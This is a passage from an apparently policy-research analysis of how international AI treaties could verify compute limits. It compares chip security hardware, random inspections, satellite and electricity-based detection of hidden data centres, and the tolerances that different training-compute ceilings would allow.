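If the two states can't agree on a single processor, each could supply its own. In Aarne and Petrie's example, all data passes through two processors that follow the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. If one side had altered its processor to hide a training run, the other side's processor would produce a different report. Other countries could trust the pair as long as the two blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cost of security might rise from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, or from $1,500 to $3,000 for a $30,000 chip.

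If the device locked whenever its two processors disagreed, each state could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. An ordinary fault in either processor would also lock the device. For verification, it would be safer to let the chip keep running and report the disagreement to inspectors. Deliberate errors could then obstruct the inspection but not shut down a data centre.

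Both states would also have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several enclosures, one inside another, each made by a different bloc.

They also describe a cheaper exchange in which China would build the enclosures for American chips and the United States would build those for Chinese chips. Each bloc would then have a strong reason to make the enclosures hard to open. They would not extend this exchange to the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other side's chips.

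### Simple instruments

A clamp around a power cable can't switch off a chip, and it has far fewer parts than a processor where someone could hide a spying function. Each state could bring its own clamp and let the other take spares apart. It is therefore easier to reassure the inspected state about an instrument like this than about any new chip, although power readings can leak secrets. A network gateway is riskier, because all the site's traffic passes through it and a fault could cut the connection.

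The inspecting state doesn't have to trust the other side's chips, but it gets weaker evidence. It has to infer what the chips are doing from electricity use or network traffic, which leaves some room for hidden work.

### A neutral facility

Petrie and colleagues think the ideal solution would be a trusted third party that inspected both sides and reported only whether they had complied. They propose security hardware because such an institution would be so hard to create. But Aarne and Petrie's plan for making that hardware trustworthy also needs an international body, which would set the standard, supervise factories and keep a registry. States might agree on this body more easily than on a third-party inspector, since it would not need to see anyone's models.

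A neutral facility for re-running training has a similar difficulty, because somebody has to supply its computers. If Chinese engineers trained a model on Huawei chips, repeating part of the run on Nvidia chips would produce larger rounding differences, so the verifier would have to accept a looser match. Using Huawei chips would give a closer match, but Washington would then depend on computers designed by a Chinese company to check China.

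Inspectors could reduce that risk by choosing the facility's chips at random from the declared data centres. China would not know in advance which chips they would choose, so it could not prepare a special batch. Random choice would not help if every Huawei chip had the same hidden flaw. Inspectors could look for such a flaw by repeating a few segments on other hardware and investigating unusually large differences in the results.

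### Chips designed in China

American law can require features on Nvidia's chips, but not on those that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were moving more of their spending to domestic chips. If that continues, features on American chips will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

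Beijing could order Huawei to adopt an agreed feature. What it would have to accept depends on the remedy.

| Remedy | What China would have to accept for Huawei's chips | Can it cover chips already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | A law requiring the shared security design | No, unless engineers can add it to existing servers |
| Joint factory checks | Foreign observers where the security devices are made | No |
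| Random destructive testing | Foreign laboratories examining samples, with the design to compare them with | Yes, if inspectors can take chips from data centres |
| Two devices | An American processor beside a Chinese one, and access to the chip's links | Perhaps, with one pair for each server |
| Simple instruments | Foreign sensors in data centres, and test recordings for each type of chip | Yes |
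| Neutral facility | A supply of Huawei chips and software | Yes |

Instruments look like the best starting point, because Huawei would not have to change its chips or reveal how they work. But Kimpson and colleagues measured power on Nvidia chips, so someone would have to repeat the work on Huawei's chips before a treaty could rely on it. A jointly designed processor could give more detailed evidence, but only after Nvidia and Huawei had both redesigned their products and customers had replaced their old chips.

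China would also have little reason to put such a processor in Huawei's chips unless the United States accepted the same one in Nvidia's. Even if both agreed, either state could secretly make chips without the processor. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose registering chip factories as well as chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for any left unregistered.

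## How much undetected compute could each regime tolerate?

Even security hardware that two rival states have built together will miss some violations, so the states have to decide how much they can tolerate. A regime's undetected-compute tolerance is the largest amount of prohibited computation it can miss and still achieve its purpose. If a treaty permits training runs of up to 10^26 FLOP, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP does little harm, because the states have already accepted runs of that size.

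A tolerance in FLOP is a better target than "secure" or "tamper-proof", because no device fully deserves either word and engineers can't tell from them when to stop. With a tolerance, the two sides can work out how many chips may go missing and how accurate their accounts must be. They may also save money. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, makes this argument about leaks from data centres. In its example, a thief who can smuggle out only 5 kilobits per second would need more than three years to steal a model with 70 billion parameters, so defences that let a little data through can protect the model at a fraction of the cost of blocking every leak.

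### The nuclear precedent

IAEA inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material rather than trying to account for every gram. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass of a bomb.

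Inspectors also have to detect diversion quickly enough. The IAEA estimates a conversion time, roughly how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts. It also sets a target detection time for each kind of material and uses these targets to decide how often to inspect, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains.

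AI verifiers could borrow both ideas, with the compute ceiling as the significant quantity and the time a hidden cluster needs to reach it as the conversion time. But a hidden cluster's total compute grows every day it runs, unlike 8 kilograms of stolen plutonium. Inspectors can also take away any plutonium they find, but a finished model may already have been copied, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says it could be infeasible for a state to prove that it has deleted every copy. Most importantly, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the significant quantity for plutonium can stay the same for decades.

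### How long a hidden cluster would need

The European Commission's hardware formula for training compute can be rearranged to give the time a cluster needs to reach a threshold:

*L* = *C* / (*N* × *H* × *U*)

Here *C* is the threshold, *N* the number of chips, *H* their peak speed and *U* the utilisation.

Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation. Together they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would reach a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 3 days, 10^25 in about 29 days, 10^26 in about 290 days and 10^27 in about 8 years.

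These times depend heavily on the assumed speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. The formula gives 18 days with the values above. The draft treaty's figure implies that each chip performs about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, 2.6 times the speed in the example. A developer might achieve that with 8-bit numbers, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At the higher speed, the 10,000 hidden chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in just over a day and 10^27 FLOP in about three years. A cautious verifier would use the fastest speed a cheat could plausibly achieve.

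### Ceilings in treaty proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a ceiling on total compute. The draft superintelligence treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27. The table uses 16-bit speeds and 40 per cent utilisation.

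| Ceiling in FLOP | Proposed by | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach it | Hidden H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Draft superintelligence treaty | 3 days | 80 |
| 10^25 | Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 800 |
| 10^26 | None of the four | 290 days | 8,000 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 8 years | 80,000 |

Eighty H100s fill ten eight-chip servers, and 20 Rubin GPUs would do the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20 million AI chips worldwide. If each were an H100, a treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 could not tolerate losing track of one chip in 250,000 for a year, while a treaty with a ceiling of 10^27 could tolerate losing track of one in 250. Monthly inspections would be far too infrequent to stop the 10,000-chip cluster from reaching the lowest ceiling, but they would give inspectors nine or ten chances to find it before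 it reached 10^26.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a proposal by Miotti and Wasil for an even lower ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 would reach in a month. No plausible system of chip records and inspections could enforce that limit against a determined state.

The plans with high training ceilings also set other limits. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need eight years to reach their training ceiling at 40 per cent utilisation, so the speed limit is the tighter constraint in practice. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher. Both plans would require licences for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a verifier trying to catch unlicensed runs would need the tighter tolerance that goes with that threshold.

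A higher ceiling is easier to verify, but it is useful only if models trained below it are safe enough. The draft superintelligence treaty sets its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP because that is slightly less than developers had used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP).

The draft treaty's limit on post-training is stricter. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models but would prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on them. One server with eight H100s could do that much in a year. A verifier enforcing this limit could hope to catch large secret projects, but not every hidden server.

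### Why the ceiling would have to fall

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of roughly 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. At a factor of 3, the requirement would fall from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 in a little over four years. At a factor of 60, the same drop would take less than 14 months. To keep blocking the same capability, the treaty would have to lower its ceiling just as fast, and the number of hidden H100s that could reach the ceiling in a year would fall from 8,000 to 80. Newer chips would lower the number further.

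This is a problem for hardware features. If new chips take four years to spread, as Ansari assumes, and progress is threefold a year, the ceiling would have to be 81 times lower at the end of those four years than when the chips first went on sale.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the ceiling at which a policy stops working. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Inspectors can still monitor known chips one at a time under any ceiling, but the cost rises as the ceiling falls.

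A small secret project may benefit less from general progress in AI than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and training data. If the paper is right, a hidden cluster would gain less from such changes, and a ceiling on large runs would slow measured progress. But the finding relies partly on extrapolation, and it can't rule out a new method that works well on small clusters.

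Critics of compute limits worry about that. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, one commenter argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that needed only modest hardware. Others replied that the plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, because chip records can't show whether someone has found a better method. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card ever became enough to train a dangerous model.

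### What random checks can establish

The formula for random inspections also shows how small a violation a verifier can expect to find. With *k* checks and a fraction *f* of the chips in violation, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

As with the factory samples, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching a 1 per cent violation. When the violating fraction *f* is small, the same chance requires about 3/*f* checks.

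If 300 random checks find no violations, a verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of chips are in violation. In a fleet of a million H100s, 1 per cent is 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation in that fleet, the verifier would need about 3,700 checks if 800 chips were involved, and about 37,000 if 80 were.

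The rule makes several assumptions:

- The verifier chooses from a complete list, since a chip that isn't on the list can't be chosen.
- The owner can't predict the choice, or repair or swap a chip after learning of it.
- The sample is small compared with the fleet. If it isn't, the formula slightly understates the chance of success.
- Every check on a chip in violation recognises the violation. If only half of them do, the verifier needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

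Shavit adjusts the rule for his weight snapshots, because a chip used in a prohibited run is useful evidence only if it recorded a snapshot during the prohibited part. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one in 30 days of work, so the adjustment is small.

He then estimates how many inspectors the world would need. His example has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a verifier who wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. That takes roughly 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors varies almost inversely with the size of the run, so by the same method, catching a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors and catching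 one of 10^27 would take two or three.

Shavit guarantees this chance of detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, because snapshots from the permitted first part of a run aren't evidence of a violation. He doubts that missing a smaller violation would matter much, since models improve slowly as compute increases. A verifier who disagreed could run the checks as if the limit were half as large, which would take about twice as many.

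A state could also make several companies contribute a few chips each to one secret run, so that no company's share stood out. Shavit proposes sampling all of their chips as a single fleet.

### Dividing the tolerance

A state that cheats has three possible sources of compute. Hidden chips are ones the state never declared. Misused chips are declared and work normally, but the owner's records omit or misdescribe some of what they do. Tampered chips are declared, but someone has altered them to give false evidence. A state could combine all three in one project, so the verifier's allowances for them must add up to no more than the total compute the regime can tolerate.

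Suppose a treaty has a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a state declares a million H100s, and the two sides agree that the regime may miss up to 10^26 FLOP a year. They could divide it like this:

| Source | Allowance per year | What the verifier must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Find any hidden stock larger than about 4,800 H100s |
| Misused declared chips | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Account for all but 0.24 per cent of the fleet's computation |
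| Tampered chips | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | Catch tampering with 800 chips, using about 3,700 random checks |

The allowances are illustrative. Hidden chips get the largest allowance because they are the hardest to find, and tampered chips get the smallest because extra random checks are relatively cheap. A project that ran undetected for two years could use up the allowances twice, so the sides would need smaller allowances if they wanted the treaty to protect them for longer.

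The allowance for misused chips would be the hardest to meet. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year, more than a hundred times the ceiling, so a small error in the accounts can conceal a large run. In the earlier 20,000-chip example, 2.3 per cent of the chip-hours were unexplained, about ten times what this division allows. Across a million H100s, the 6 per cent margin that Kimpson and colleagues found for power meters in the best case would be almost 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, nearly twenty times the whole tolerance. However, a cheat would have trouble training one model with capacity spread so thinly.

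With a ceiling of 10^24, the same division would require accounts accurate to about one part in 40,000, which no existing method approaches. States that wanted a ceiling that low could not rely on accounting and would have to restrict what the declared chips can do, or switch many of them off. Baker and colleagues expect that security features in the chips themselves could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, which is a good reason to develop them for a treaty even if simpler tools come first.

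The division also depends on how easily a cheater can combine computing power from separate sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out one large run. The verifier can concentrate on gaps large enough to support a run on their own if distributed training works badly, but otherwise has to add up the small gaps too.

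### What each goal can afford to miss

Export controls can work despite some smuggling, as long as the smuggled chips add little to what the rival gets lawfully from imports and its own factories. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 30 per cent of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 6 per cent. An exporter might reasonably tolerate 6 per cent, but it would be hard to consider the controls successful at 30 per cent.

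Measuring smuggled compute as a share of the exporter's own production can understate its effect. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China. At the low end of that range, smuggling just under 5 per cent of the American total to China would cut the ratio to 10 to 1. It is better to measure smuggled compute as a share of the rival's lawful supply, but an exporter could reduce that share by selling the rival more chips, which would defeat the purpose of the controls.

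How much undetected compute a regime can tolerate also depends on who gets the chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that the real issue was whether China could concentrate enough of them in one laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. If a tenth of those went to a single developer, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. The same chips would be much less of a concern if they were scattered among hundreds of universities.

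A domestic regulator has to detect every training run above the legal threshold, however much computation takes place below it. A company could train a hundred models with 10^24 FLOP each without passing the EU threshold, while one unreported run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would break the law. The regulator can tolerate a moderate error in a run's estimated size, and the Commission already accepts estimates within 30 per cent. Missing a run entirely is more serious, especially if the law is meant to cover only the 10 or 20 most advanced models.

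Under a reporting law, a regulator can usually accept discovering a training run late, because it can still fine the company and have the model tested. If the law required a licence before training, the regulator would have to discover an unlicensed run before it finished. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that rely on legal liability or company reports and accept less assurance.

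For a treaty, the important quantity is the largest secret project a state could assemble. The size the other side can tolerate depends on how much development the treaty allows. If lawful development continues under supervision, a secret project with a small share of the lawful projects' compute will probably fall behind them. If the treaty stops all development, the same project could eventually produce the world's most advanced model. A halt therefore needs a much smaller tolerance than a slowdown, and that tolerance has to be set as an absolute amount of compute.

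Barnett warns that a state can track most of the world's chips and still miss enough for a large training run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If there are 20 million, the other 1.5 per cent is 300,000 chips. If those were all H100s and a single project used them, it could reach even the 10^27 ceiling in a little over three months.

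Bringing that many chips together in secret would be difficult, and so would using them where they are. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimates that a prohibited run distributed this way would need tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each site to set it up and maintain it, and any technician could report what they had seen.

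## How much compute would escape both chip records and outside detection?

Random checks and compute accounting work only on chips the verifier knows about. A state that wanted to cheat would prefer unrecorded chips without governance features. How many it could keep depends on how soon better chips replace the old ones and how much of the old stock other governments could find from sales records, satellite images, electricity data and informants.

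### Chips already sold

In April 2026 Ansari still relied on CNAS's 2024 estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. If a manufacturer started work at the end of 2026, it could sell the first fully equipped chips between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. They would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Separate devices might arrive sooner. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. That timeline is optimistic because no working prototype exists.

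A firmware update would be even quicker, but it can only use circuits that the chip already has. On chips with a protected signing key, it could add replies to location checks, Petrie's operating licence, or signed totals from the existing operation counters. It can't add a tamper-resistant enclosure, a guarantee processor or off-switches wired into the silicon. An owner who is hiding a chip also won't install the update.

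Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and, from today, every new chip has the required features. After two years, the stock is four times as large and three-quarters of it is equipped. In general, if the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, the equipped share after *t* years is

1 − 1/*g*^*t*.

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, equipped chips would make up 91 per cent of capacity two years after the change and 99 per cent after four. These percentages understate the problem, because every chip sold before the change could still be running.

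The longer equipped chips take to go on sale, the larger the unequipped stock becomes. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the stock increases by about 10 per cent a month. It would grow sixfold during eighteen months of development. Over four years it would grow almost 120-fold, if that rate continued.

Old chips eventually leave service. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on the H100's generation. Commercial developers retire chips when newer ones do the same work more cheaply, but a secret project that can't buy newer chips would have reason to keep its old ones until they broke.

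### Why old chips matter more to a treaty

For an exporter, old chips matter less as the rival's total grows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate would be about a third of China's compute. If China's total tripled without more smuggling, the smuggled share would fall to about a ninth. The exporter can also put new features on every chip it sells from now on, so its position improves as the old chips make up less of the total.

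Under a treaty with a ceiling on training compute, older chips don't matter less as the rest of the world buys newer ones. A thousand H100s can perform as many prohibited operations in 2030 as in 2026. If the treaty's members lower the ceiling to keep up with better algorithms, the same chips become more dangerous every year.

The old chips that a state declares are less of a problem because inspectors can count them, seal their servers and attach power sensors, even if the chips can't produce trustworthy data about themselves.

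### Tracking new chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten treat new and existing chips as separate problems. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of tracking feasible because so few companies can make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC dominates the packaging that joins processor and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten would follow each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. They think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because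 it would be too large and complicated.

A state with its own declared factories has easier options. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how it could report the right number of chipmaking machines but understate their output, or install undeclared machines. It could also divert finished chips from a data centre, a warehouse or a facility that was supposed to destroy them. Inspectors at the factories could look for undeclared machines. The paper suggests storing chips for a compulsory period before destruction, so that they would be unusable or obsolete by the time anyone could steal them. A state could still use obsolete chips to exceed a low compute limit, so storage would protect a limit of 10^27 FLOP much better than one of 10^24.

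*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A state could spread a training run over many small sites that are each hard to find. Tracking from the factory does not cover chips sold before it starts, so governments would need sales records for those.

### Finding the owners

Epoch AI has the best public count of who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest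 hidden cluster.

The unit is probably H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its ownership data that had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, an amount it described as about 5 per cent of the total.

That correction also shows how easily the count can go wrong. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so it had counted them twice. This one error about a large, well-known American company was as big as the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. Governments would probably count much more accurately, because they could require sellers to hand over records that Epoch AI can't see. But a company that resold its chips years ago may have kept poor records of the buyers, and smugglers have good reason not to keep records at all.

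It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only about 3 million of the 20.2 million, or 15 per cent. Its researchers concentrated on big sites they could confirm from public sources, so a wider search would find more.

### What satellites can see

Outside evidence can reveal a lot about a large site that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska data centre holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 megawatts of power for its computers. The estimate draws on satellite images, regulatory filings and data about chip availability and efficiency. Cooling equipment is the main visual clue, because modern AI data centres produce so much heat that the equipment extends outside the building. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans, according to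 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The clue gets weaker as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, allowing about a kilowatt per H100:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat, which usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building would stand out.
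- At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary commercial air conditioning.

They conclude that satellites can find most unconcealed sites above 10 megawatts, and that detection becomes much harder below that. One piece of evidence for this limit is a data centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range, and the case for 10 megawatts rests more on the cooling equipment.

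Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample. If there were 20, detecting all of them would still be consistent with a method that misses one large site in eight. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which would matter a lot in a search of millions of buildings. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-research analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

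The limit depends on heat, so more compute fits under it as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At that efficiency, a site just under 10 megawatts could hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues also doubt that inspections would find a well-hidden site with strong security. Nobody has tested how well concealment works against a determined search, so the range is an informed judgement. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspected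 site, including an underground one, but someone has to place them nearby.

### What electricity records can show

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that small sites can be found from their electricity use. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, so it could go unnoticed among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States.

Parshall (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* by considering both how much electricity customers use and when they use it. Sixteen H100s in their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26, as much as 20 American households use. Training also runs day and night, while most businesses close at night. Parshall measures this difference with the load factor, which is a customer's average load divided by its peak. The load factor is about 0.5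 for a typical business and would be close to 1 for a site that trains continuously.

Few buildings use power that steadily. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. In a government model of the national building stock, about eight out of 492,000 did. The sample wasn't representative and the model may simplify too much, so the true share is probably somewhere in between. Even if the sample's share held nationally, inspectors would have only about 3,700 buildings to visit. Parshall's argument is the stronger one for sites with their own meter in a country whose utilities cooperate.

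Utilities have used electricity data to help find hidden cannabis growers. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro compared the electricity entering each part of the network with the total on its customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. That comparison reveals only electricity nobody has paid for, so the utility would have to detect a secret data centre that paid its bills by noticing its unusual pattern of use.

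Hidden chips are harder to spot when they draw power from behind the meter of a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the hidden chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each conceal 16 H100s. Since the records would not show which sites host hidden chips, inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. The table shows how many visits a year would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years, which is also the time limit for the run. Parshall did not cover 10^24 FLOP, so the first row extends the method.

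| Size of secret run in FLOP | 16-chip sites needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | About 91,000 |
| 10^25 | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | About 2,600 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | About 270 |

The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a real agency could handle the number needed for each of the three larger runs. If small sites could also be hidden inside much larger hosts, Parshall's figures rise to about 40,000 inspections a year for 10^25 FLOP and about 6,700 for 10^26. For the smallest run, inspectors would have to visit more than three-quarters of all possible hosts, which no country is likely to accept.

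These figures assume that inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit, and they exclude sites that generate their own electricity. Most importantly for a treaty, Parshall assumes that the meter readings are accurate. That is reasonable when an American regulator is looking for an American company, but a rival state hiding a data centre could also falsify its utilities' records. Foreign inspectors might ask to install their own meters on local power lines, but the United States alone has about 200,000 of them. Grid monitoring therefore looks much more useful to a domestic regulator, or to a state policing its own companies under a treaty, than to a state checking its rival.

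### People who might talk

Every hidden site needs people to build and run it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists researchers, data-centre operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors as possible whistleblowers. It justifies relying on them by arguing that states would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI, and that some of those people would work on the secret projects.

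Projects with more people are also more likely to be exposed by an insider, by the same arithmetic as for random inspections. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance of exposure would be 95 per cent with 300 people but only 18 per cent with 20. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a state can choose the most loyal people and threaten the rest.

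Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues rank them among the methods that could be ready soonest. They say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels, financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, and public statements by world leaders that taking part in secret AI development is a serious offence even under orders. But it also argues that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace, and the research needs relatively few chips.

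Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems. But the IAEA's safeguards focused on declared sites, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The paper adds that each of those weapons programmes was discovered by other states or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Other states might not have that long to discover a violation of an AI treaty, since a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

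Intelligence agencies can combine all these sources, but outsiders can't judge how well. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. The AI Futures Project estimates, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before a treaty could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which can't be compared directly with today's stock because the scenario's treaty comes later, when the world has many more chips. The same percentages of today's 20 million H100-equivalents would be 20,000 to 280,000. The range depends heavily on judgement, and the project says its own team had different intuitions about secret projects.

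### What escapes, compared with the ceilings

The table shows how long each of these hidden stocks would take to reach the ceilings in treaty proposals if a single project used every chip at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a site satellites would probably miss) | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
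| 20,000 (AI Futures Project, low end) | 35 hours | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 (largest concealed site not ruled out) | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 280,000 (AI Futures Project, high end) | 2.5 hours | 1 day | 10 days | 103 days |
| 1 million (no known owner) | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The last row is a worst case, since the million chips probably belong to many owners who aren't hiding anything. A hidden stock of 20,000 chips could take years to exceed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors and informants time to find it. But if the ceiling were 10^24, even the thousand chips in the top row would exceed it within little more than a month. The hidden stock therefore limits how well a ceiling that low can be enforced, whatever features the declared chips have.

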